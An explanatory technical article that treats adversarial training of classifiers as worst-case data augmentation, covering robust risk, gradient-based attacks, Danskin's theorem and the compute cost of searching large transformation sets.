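# Adversarial training as worst-case data augmentation, and the limits of searching the set of transformations

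## What are data augmentation and adversarial training?

Data augmentation and adversarial training both train a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples. Data augmentation uses ordinary alterations, such as a slight rotation of a photograph, usually picked at random by a program. In adversarial training, a program searches for the alterations on which the current model does worst. Researchers use data augmentation mainly to make models more accurate on new data, and adversarial training to make them harder to mislead. The two procedures have much the same form, and one can view adversarial training as data augmentation with the worst possible choice of alteration.

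### Training a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed number of classes. Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. Such a network computes a probability for each class from an input x and outputs the class with the highest probability (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Security Matters*). The probabilities also depend on the network's parameters, millions of adjustable numbers written together as θ.

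A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

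$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here yᵢ is the correct label of example xᵢ, and L is the loss. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so training uses small corrections called gradient steps. In each step, a forward pass computes the network's probabilities and the loss for a small batch of examples. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation to find the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise for each parameter if that parameter rose slightly. The program then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

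The backward pass can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. A program can use this gradient to change the image in a way that raises the loss, while leaving the network unchanged. Most adversarial training of image classifiers relies on this technique.

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of images. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. A typical network takes in each photograph as 150,528 numbers.

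### Altered copies and their labels

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, define data augmentation as enlarging a dataset by transforming its samples with predefined functions. For example, experiments in *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (2018) used fifteen rotations, evenly spaced from −30 to 30 degrees. One of these is 0 degrees, so an MNIST image of a handwritten 4 gives fourteen new images, each labeled "4". The benefit on ordinary test images can be modest. In *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020), adding rotated digits to the training data corrected 57 of 10,000 test predictions and made 18 correct ones wrong.

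The same procedure works for text. If a film review that reads "The acting was dreadful" is labeled "negative", a program can replace "dreadful" with its synonym "awful" to produce a second negative review that no one has to write or label.

Nobody has to label the new example, because the program copies the old label. The copied label is correct only if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Otherwise, the network trains on a wrong label. Because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed all rotations when training on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It also removed sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame can look like a 3. How far to rotate an image depends on the data. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) puts the helpful range at 1 to 30 degrees for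 most image tasks and warns against large angles for digits and text. Replacing words with synonyms can also make the copied label wrong. "Cheap" can mean "inexpensive" or "shoddy", so a substitution that preserves the verdict of one hotel review can reverse the verdict of another.

A *transformation*, written a, is a rule that alters an input without changing its correct label; a(x) is the altered input. The *transformation set*, written A, contains all the transformations allowed for an example. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues let A consist of five clockwise rotations, by 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Whoever chooses A assumes that every transformation in it preserves the label, and no training procedure checks this assumption.

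### Adversarial examples

The idea of a classifier with an opponent is older than deep learning. Li and colleagues trace it to work on spam filters. Researchers modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game, and showed that a spammer could get a message through by adding harmless words to it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image that a deep network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with numerical optimisation. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard for a person to see. They named the altered images *adversarial examples*.

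Adversarial changes can reduce accuracy more than random noise does, even when they are much smaller. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits almost unreadable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples made for one network also misled others, including some trained on entirely different images, which suggests that these examples are not accidents of a single training run.

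Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only a standard penalty on large weights. The error improved only when they altered the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as the images, and the optimisation took a lot of computation.

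Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap by replacing the optimisation with a single gradient calculation:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The formula uses only the sign of this gradient, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the loss, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises it. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network without adversarial training got 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on a loss that weighted the original digits and freshly altered ones equally, and the error on altered digits fell to 17.9%.

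The limit on δ in this method is an instance of a *norm ball*, the set of all perturbations whose size, by a chosen measure, is at most ε:

$$B_\epsilon = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The subscript p sets how the size of a perturbation is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, and with p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is p = ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each of the 3,072 numbers in an image change by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Every δ in the ball defines a transformation, "add δ to the input", so the ball is a transformation set like the five rotations, but vastly larger.

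Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people who augment data with shifts or rotations expect to meet shifted and rotated images later, whereas adversarial perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally. The argument for keeping the original label also differs, since it rests entirely on the perturbation being small. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that this argument fails if every pixel may change by more than half the brightness range, because one can then turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

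### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard formulation. Written for a general transformation set, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a(x), y)\Big]$$

where D is the source from which examples come and 𝔼 is the average over it. In words: choose the parameters that make the average loss small when each example appears in the altered form that gives the highest loss. The member of A that gives this highest loss is the *worst-case transformation*, and the search for it is the *inner maximisation*. A program carries out the training as a loop:

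1. Take a batch of training examples with their labels.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and look in A, for each example, for an alteration that gives a high loss.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on the altered examples, with the original labels, and update the parameters.
4. Go on to the next batch and search afresh, because the network has changed and last round's bad alterations may no longer be bad.

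The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) outlines the same steps but adds ordinary augmentation before step 2. The two methods combine easily, and Mądry and colleagues used random crops and flips on CIFAR-10. For step 2, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps instead of the single step Goodfellow and colleagues used.

### Clean accuracy, robust risk and robust accuracy

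*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test examples that a classifier h labels correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. *Robust risk* is the expected error when every example appears in its worst transformed version:

$$R_A(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[h(a(x)) \neq y]\Big]$$

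Wang and colleagues use this definition, as do Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, with slightly different notation. If A contains only the rule "change nothing", robust risk is the ordinary error rate. With a larger A it is much stricter, because an example counts as an error if the model mislabels even one transformed version of it. A network that correctly labels four of the five rotated copies of every digit but mislabels the fifth has a robust risk of 100%.

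The rotation test shows that the two standards can give very different results. Without augmentation, the MNIST network of Wang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but it labelled only 28.9% of test digits correctly at all five angles. Adding rotated copies to the training data raised the share labelled correctly at all five angles to 93.6%, with clean accuracy at 99.0%. With only five rotations, a program can try each one. Checking every transformation in the set is called *enumeration*, and the share of examples labelled correctly under all of them is the *exhaustive accuracy*.

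For a norm ball no such check is feasible. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain, researchers run a set of strong search algorithms instead and count an example as robust if all of them fail. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test examples that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated search. If T(xᵢ) denotes the transformations that the search tries on example xᵢ, including no change, then

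$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in T(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[h(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

Since T(xᵢ) is only part of A, this figure can overstate but never understate how many test examples withstand all of A. For example, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard collection of four search methods. That score would rank the model first, but a search adapted to its unusual design lowers the figure to 73.10%, which ranks it second, behind a model with 73.71%.

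Although the measured robust accuracies are only upper limits, they show that adversarial training helps considerably but leaves the problem open. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 87.3% and 45.8% at the same ε, and the model now at the top of RobustBench reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for the most robust model, at the smaller limit of 4/255, while the best ordinary model has 91.00% clean accuracy.

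An incomplete search affects training as well as testing. The formula for adversarial training uses the worst member of A at every step, so a program that uses a milder one trains the network on an easier problem. Finding the worst of five rotations takes five forward passes, but some sets cannot be searched this way.

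## In what sense does adversarial training pick the worst augmentation?

Ordinary data augmentation and adversarial training can use the same transformation set, labels and training loop. For each example, ordinary augmentation averages the losses on the altered copies, while adversarial training takes the largest loss.

### Average and maximum

Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, write ordinary augmentation as an average over transformations drawn from a fixed probability distribution G on A. The two training problems are then

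$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim G}\big[L(\theta, a(x_i), y_i)\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x_i), y_i)$$

Suppose that A contains four transformations of a handwritten 4, and that G gives each a probability of 1/4. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has a single parameter θ, currently 0, and that the loss on each transformed image is linear in θ. The slope is the change in loss per unit of θ.

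| Transformation | Loss at θ = 0 | Slope | Loss at θ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Clockwise rotation | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Anticlockwise rotation | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sideways shift | 0.5 | −1 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| **Worst** | 0.9 | 2 | 0.7 |

At θ = 0, ordinary augmentation assigns this example a loss of 0.5, and adversarial training assigns it 0.9. An adversarial training step uses only the clockwise rotation, whose loss has a slope of 2. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves to −0.2. The loss on the rotation drops to 0.5, but the loss on the sideways shift rises to 0.7, so the shift is now the worst. If the program kept training on the rotation, the next step would take θ to −0.4, where the loss would be only 0.1 on the rotation but 0.9 on the shift, the same as the worst loss at the start. Adversarial training therefore has to search for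 the worst transformation again after every update.

Minimising the average loss also gives a different model from minimising the worst loss. For θ between −0.4 and 0, the average loss is lowest at θ = −0.4, where it is 0.25 and the worst loss is 0.9. The worst loss is lowest at about θ = −0.13, where it is 0.63 and the average loss is 0.42.

If the loss is never negative, its maximum over k equally likely transformations is at most k times its average. A model with an average loss of zero therefore has a worst-case loss of zero. With four transformations, a small average also guarantees a fairly small maximum, but with a million, the maximum can be a million times the average.

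Goodfellow and colleagues also trained their MNIST network on digits with random noise added from the same norm ball. The network misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by their gradient-sign method when the training noise added or subtracted the full ε at each pixel, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Adversarial training had reduced this error to 17.9%.

A linear model shows why random noise helps so little. Suppose each of n pixels has a weight of size m. A perturbation that changes each pixel by ε, matching the sign of its weight, changes the output by εmn. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only εm√n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the matched perturbation has 28 times the typical effect of a random one. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as "hard example mining" among noisy inputs, meaning that it trains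 only on the noisy copies that are difficult for the model to classify.

Adversarial training picks the augmentation with the highest loss, which the classifier may still classify correctly. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives an example with four classes. If an altered picture of a dog receives probabilities of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat", the classifier is wrong and the cross-entropy loss is 0.71. If another altered copy receives 0.26 for "dog" and at most 0.25 for every other class, the classifier is right, but the loss is 1.35. A search for the highest loss therefore picks the second copy, even though only the first is misclassified.

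*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having the search maximise a wrong class's lead over the correct one, while the network still trains on cross-entropy. Cevher reports CIFAR-10 results for both methods with ten search steps per training update. At their best points in training, the new method had 45.2% accuracy under a 40-step PGD search and standard adversarial training had 45.9%. By the end of training, the new method still had 45.0%, but standard adversarial training had fallen to 39.5%. With 20 search steps per update, the new method reached 49.2% at its best point.

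### The gradient at the worst transformation

A training step needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ, and the worst transformation also depends on θ. In the four-transformation example, this dependence doesn't affect the gradient at θ = 0. The clockwise rotation's loss there is 0.4 higher than the next highest, so it remains the worst transformation when θ changes slightly. Near 0 the worst-case loss is therefore 0.9 + 2θ, and the other three transformations don't affect its slope.

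In a continuous set, the worst transformation may shift with every small change in θ. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, covers this case. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example, and let A*(θ) contain every transformation that attains it. The theorem requires A to be compact, as finite sets and norm balls are, and the loss and its gradient in θ to vary continuously. The rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is then

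$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{a\in A^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, a(x), y)$$

If a single transformation a* attains the maximum, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, a^*(x), y)$$

A program can therefore find the worst transformation a*, hold it fixed and run an ordinary backward pass on the altered example. It can ignore how a* depends on θ.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a small step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, if that gradient is not zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

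The problem arises when several transformations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a rotation and a shift are tied. Let the gradient of the loss be (2, 1) for the rotation and (−1, 1) for the shift. A step against the rotation's gradient changes the parameters by (−2t, −t), where t is a small positive number. The loss on the rotation falls by 5t, but the loss on the shift rises by t, and so does the worst-case loss. A step of (0, −t) would lower both losses by t, but finding such a step requires both gradients.

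Mądry and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, and infer that it must fall in the opposite direction. But when several perturbations tie for the worst, the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher illustrates this with the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but moving θ in either direction increases |θ|.

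Training can lead towards a tie, where several transformations share the highest loss. In the four-transformation example, the worst-case loss is lowest where the clockwise rotation and the sideways shift tie. Real networks come close to this. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, it found widely separated perturbations with very similar losses. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, an update that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it less robust to others made from the same input.

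Latorre and colleagues propose a method that computes many maximisers and combines their gradients into a step that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling a layer's outputs). PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They note that current theory cannot explain this result. Their collaborator Cevher remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

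Practical training also departs from the theorem because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at some points and PGD may stop at a transformation that is not the worst. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the inexact search means Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller part of A, so the step still makes progress against an adversary restricted to that part. This argument also assumes that no tie for the worst transformation interferes. Their observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training is better support for the usual procedure.

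### The adversary as an augmentation distribution

One can also write the maximum as an average. For a finite set A,

$$\max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x), y) = \max_{\lambda} \sum_{a\in A} \lambda(a)\, L(\theta, a(x), y)$$

where λ ranges over all probability distributions on A. No average can exceed the largest number in it, so the right side is at most the left. A distribution that gives probability 1 to the worst transformation attains equality. In the four-transformation example at θ = 0, equal probabilities give 0.5, an even split between the clockwise rotation and the shift gives 0.7, and certainty on the rotation gives 0.9.

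This identity makes the comparison with data augmentation exact. Both methods minimise an average loss over transformed copies. In ordinary augmentation, someone fixes the distribution of transformations in advance, usually the same one for every example. Adversarial training uses the distribution that currently gives the highest average loss, which, as Hounie and colleagues emphasise, depends on both the example and the model.

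Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples fits the same view. Hounie and colleagues show that if the adversarial term has weight γ relative to the clean term, the mixture is equivalent to leaving the example unchanged with probability 1/(1+γ) and otherwise drawing a transformation from the adversary's distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two terms equally, so γ = 1. With this weighting, if the unchanged example has a loss of 0.2 and the worst transformation has a loss of 0.9, the average loss is 0.55.

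Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, extend the identity to continuous sets and treat random data augmentation as a special case with a sub-optimal distribution. They use distributions that have a density, which spreads probability over a region and cannot put all of it on one point. They derive a density of the form

$$\lambda(a) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; L(\theta, a(x), y) - \mu\big)}{\gamma}$$

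Here μ is a threshold, and γ, previously a mixing weight, is now the constant that makes the total probability 1. Transformations with a loss below μ have probability zero, and the density elsewhere grows with how far the loss exceeds μ.

Suppose A contains all rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, and the loss peaks at 0.9 for a rotation of 20 degrees and drops by 0.01 for each degree away from it. Choosing angles uniformly at random gives an average loss of 0.683. The density above gives 0.867 with μ = 0.8 and 0.897 with μ = 0.89. Raising μ further brings the average arbitrarily close to 0.9, but no density reaches 0.9, because every density puts some probability on angles with a lower loss. A density can reach the maximum only if the loss equals its maximum over a whole region of angles.

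Robey and colleagues conclude that solving the adversarial training problem does not require exact worst-case perturbations. For a loss with a single peak, this is true only in the sense that the average loss under a density can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Optimizing over densities has a mathematical advantage, because the average loss is linear in the density λ even when the loss is a complicated function of a. But a density whose average loss is nearly maximal must concentrate near the peak, so a program still has to find where the loss is high. Both groups use algorithms that sample from such densities.

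### A choice for each example or one for all

Adversarial training maximizes the loss over transformations for each example before averaging, so each example can have a different worst transformation. Maximizing the average loss instead makes all examples share one transformation. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) study this second version in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, where an attacker must commit to a transformation before seeing the test examples.

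Suppose one example has a loss of 1 under transformation a and 0 under transformation b, and a second example has the reverse. If the attacker chooses a transformation separately for each example, the average loss is 1. If both examples must share a transformation, the average is 0.5 whether the attacker chooses a or b. In this case, the attacker's best shared choice is no worse for the model than a random one.

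In general, writing Lᵢ(a) for the loss on example i under transformation a,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim G}\,L_i(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A} L_i(a)$$

The left side is ordinary augmentation with one distribution for all examples, the middle applies the single worst shared transformation to every example, and the right side is adversarial training. A low value on the right guarantees low values for the other two, but a model that withstands every shared transformation may still fail when an attacker can choose a different one for each input.

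The shared version is realistic when an attacker prepares the attack before seeing the inputs. Montasser and colleagues mention printed patches that mislead image classifiers and attack prompts for large language models. They also show that the distinction does not always matter. If some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors under any transformation in A, fitting the training set together with all its transformed copies is enough to learn a classifier with low error under every shared transformation. When A is finite, this is ordinary augmentation with every copy included.

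### How the idea developed

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published work on decisions that minimise the maximum risk. In machine learning, *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, defined the loss on an example as its loss under the "worst case transformation", before adversarial examples were discovered for deep networks. They trained support vector machines, which classify a new input by comparing it with a selection of stored training examples called support vectors.

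The cost is hard to minimise, so Teo and colleagues minimised a convex upper bound on it, which has no local minima that could trap the training. They took its gradient at the worst transformation, as adversarial training does now. Ties for the worst transformation do less harm in a convex problem, which training a deep network is not. In a convex problem, a small step based on one of the tied transformations may briefly raise the loss, but it still brings the parameters closer to the best ones.

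Their digit experiment compared the worst-case method with full augmentation, using 20 transformations of MNIST digits (shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears) and only 10 to 50 original examples per digit. One classifier trained on all the transformed copies. The other kept a list of transformed copies for each example and added a copy only when it violated the training conditions by more than any already on the list. Both were considerably more accurate than a classifier trained without transformations, and the worst-case method needed roughly half as many support vectors as full augmentation.

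Teo and colleagues also applied the method to spam, where the transformations rescaled the counts of a limited number of words in an email. There were too many combinations to enumerate, but for their type of classifier, a procedure based on sorting could find the worst one efficiently.

In 2016, Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues brought the same idea to augmentation for deep networks in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification*. They searched for a small transformation of each training image that maximised the classification loss. To find it, they approximated the loss by a linear function in a small region, solved that simpler problem, and repeated the process from the new point. They presented the method as a way to choose augmentations automatically, aiming to improve accuracy as well as robustness.

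Mądry and colleagues used the min-max problem to connect earlier attacks and defences. They describe the gradient-sign method as solving the inner maximisation for a linear approximation of the loss, and training against several attacks at once as searching the same set more thoroughly. They concentrated on norm balls, although the formula allows any set of perturbations.

### The objection that adversarial inputs are unnatural

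The main objection to treating adversarial training as augmentation, made by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that adversarial inputs rarely occur naturally. *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) accepts that adversarial examples can count as augmentation, but argues that augmentation should supply more examples of natural data. For images, this calls for structured changes that approximate real movements of the objects, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale, rather than arbitrary changes to individual pixels.

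The objection is strong for norm balls but does not apply to worst-case choice in general, because whether individual inputs look natural depends on A and not on how a member is chosen from it. If A contains only small rotations, for example, the worst member is a small rotation that random augmentation could also have produced.

The choice rule affects how often each input appears. If a model has high loss on large clockwise rotations, adversarial training will keep selecting them, even if photographs in use are nearly always upright. According to Hounie and colleagues, augmentation is meant to make a small dataset better represent the true distribution, but a badly chosen distribution of transformations can introduce errors that outweigh the benefit. Adversarial selection doesn't account for how often each transformation occurs naturally, so the average loss on the selected inputs is usually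 a poor estimate of the loss in ordinary use.

The worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss under any distribution of transformations in A. A low worst-case loss therefore guarantees a low average loss, even under a natural distribution that nobody has measured. This is useful when the frequencies of the transformations are unknown or when an opponent controls them. However, the model must devote capacity to inputs that may never arise.

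Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST, it reduced the test error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Both groups used perturbations within norm balls, so the CIFAR-10 result does not show that training on worst-case rotations or shifts would reduce accuracy as much.

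## How large do transformation sets get, and what does searching all of one cost?

Enumeration always finds the worst-case transformation, but it takes a forward pass for every member of the set. This is practical for six transformations, but a few hundred already take a lot of compute, and many sets have millions of members or more.

### Six versions of a news article

*MANTIS* (2026) uses enumeration to train a fake news detector. A detector that relies on tone can classify an article differently after a rewrite, even if the claims stay the same. The transformations in *MANTIS* therefore change only the presentation. Each changes one feature in one direction. It can make the writing style resemble that of a mainstream newsroom or a tabloid, make the emotion neutral or stronger, or change the framing to stress public information or to attract attention.

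The language model GPT-5-mini wrote all six versions of each English article before training began, without access to the article's label. Two annotators compared 60 originals, half of them in Chinese, with their rewrites and found that 58 rewrites preserved the factual claims. Copying the original's label to a rewrite is therefore usually safe.

At every training step, the program computes the detector's loss on all six versions and picks the version with the highest. It then updates the detector, an adapted copy of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, on a weighted sum of the losses on the original article and the chosen version. This takes eight forward and two backward passes per article. If a forward and a backward pass use the same amount of compute, that is five times the compute of training on the original alone.

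The main measure of failure is the share of articles that the detector mislabels in at least one of three rewritten forms, one for each feature. The measure excludes articles that the detector mislabels in their original form.

| Training data | GossipCop (entertainment news) | PolitiFact (political news) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 9.13% | 11.84% |
| Original and a random version | 8.95% | 9.83% |
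| Original and the worst version | 5.06% | 7.51% |

On GossipCop, choosing versions at random barely helped, while choosing the worst ones cut the failure rate by almost half. The difference between the two is more than 40 of the 1,584 test articles. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, and the difference there is about two.

The changes that cause errors also differ between articles, which is a reason to run a separate search for each article. Before this training, Llama 3.1 mislabelled 41 GossipCop articles only when the style changed, 42 only when the emotion changed and 82 only when the framing changed.

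The search is exact for the six stored versions, but *MANTIS* acknowledges that these six cannot represent every way of presenting a story. They also leave out combinations of changes. If a rewrite could leave each of the three features alone or change it in either direction, there would be 3³ − 1 = 26 versions besides the original.

### The cost of a grid

Let F be the cost of a forward pass on one example and B the cost of a backward pass. An ordinary training step costs F + B. A step that tries all m members of a set and trains on the worst costs mF + B, so enumeration multiplies the cost of training by

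$$\frac{mF + B}{F + B} = \frac{m+1}{2} \quad \text{if } F = B$$

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) count passes this way for training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and get a factor of roughly six. They also tested their image classifiers on a grid that combines five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations. The shifts go up to about 10% of the image size and the rotations up to 30 degrees, in either direction.

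The grid has 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 members. If a forward and a backward pass take equal compute, searching the whole grid at every training step would multiply the training compute by 388, and a one-day run would take more than a year. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the factor is 259.

Engstrom and colleagues could search the whole grid in testing because a test searches it only once per image. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that takes 7.75 million forward passes. Searching the grid during training, with 200 passes through the 50,000 training images, would take 7.75 billion.

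A program can store all 775 versions of an image in advance, just as *MANTIS* stores its six rewrites, but their losses change whenever the parameters change, so each search must compute them again. The program could search only on every tenth pass through the data and reuse the transformation it found for each image in between, which would reduce the factor from 388 to about 40. But most updates would then use a transformation that may no longer be the worst.

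### Infinitely many angles, finitely many images

The 31 rotations in the grid leave out infinitely many angles in between. But a digital image consists of whole numbers, which can reduce a continuous set of transformations to a finite set of images. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, use this fact to check every rotation of an image within a given range. Their program moves each pixel along a circle and rounds its new position to the nearest pixel. The rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns, so the program calculates every angle at which this happens to any pixel. All rotations between two neighbouring angles produce the same image, so the program needs to try only one of them.

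With rotations limited to 2 degrees in either direction, at most 95,496 angles remain for a 224-by-224-pixel image and 225,552 for a 299-by-299 one. Checking one image's rotations with VGG-19, a large image classifier, took an average of 714.5 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. At that speed, one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take 29 years.

These counts assume rounding to the nearest pixel. Many programs blend the values of neighbouring pixels instead, so the image changes more gradually with the angle and there are more distinct images to check.

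### Combinations of edits

Applying several transformations in a row multiplies the number of options. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) uses 14 image operations, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, with strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. With ten nonzero strengths, there are 140 ways to choose one operation, 140² = 19,600 sequences of two and 140³ = 2,744,000 sequences of three. The number of distinct images is smaller, because one operation leaves the image unchanged, but trying all the three-step sequences would still multiply the computation needed for training by about 1.4 million. *RandAugment* avoids any such search by picking operations at random and giving them all the same strength.

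Small edits to text add up in the same way. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, give three examples:

| Allowed edits | Where | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 deletions of words such as "the" or "of", and up to 2 replacements of words by synonyms | A text of 56 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) | At most 68,002 |
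| Up to 4 deletions of characters, and up to 2 replacements by a neighbouring key | The first 30 characters of a 300-character text | 7,499,469 |
| Up to 4 deletions of characters, and up to 1 replacement by a neighbouring key | Anywhere in a 300-character text | 20,252,321,116 |

The last set is about 2,700 times as large as the one before it, although it allows one fewer replacement. It is larger because edits can occur in more places. There are 27,405 ways to choose four characters out of 30, but 330,791,175 ways to choose four out of 300.

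Zhang and colleagues could enumerate the word-level set to measure exhaustive accuracy, but they describe this as infeasible for both character-level sets. Even at 100,000 texts per second, searching the largest set would take more than two days for a single example. For training, they search over some kinds of edit and compute a bound that covers the others.

With a fixed limit on the number of edits, the count grows only as a power of the text's length, but without one it grows exponentially. For example, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, ways to choose which characters to delete from a 300-character text. The possible prompts for a language model are also too numerous to list.

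### Changing every pixel at once

In the usual norm ball for CIFAR-10, with p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 options. The number of perturbations is therefore at most

$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

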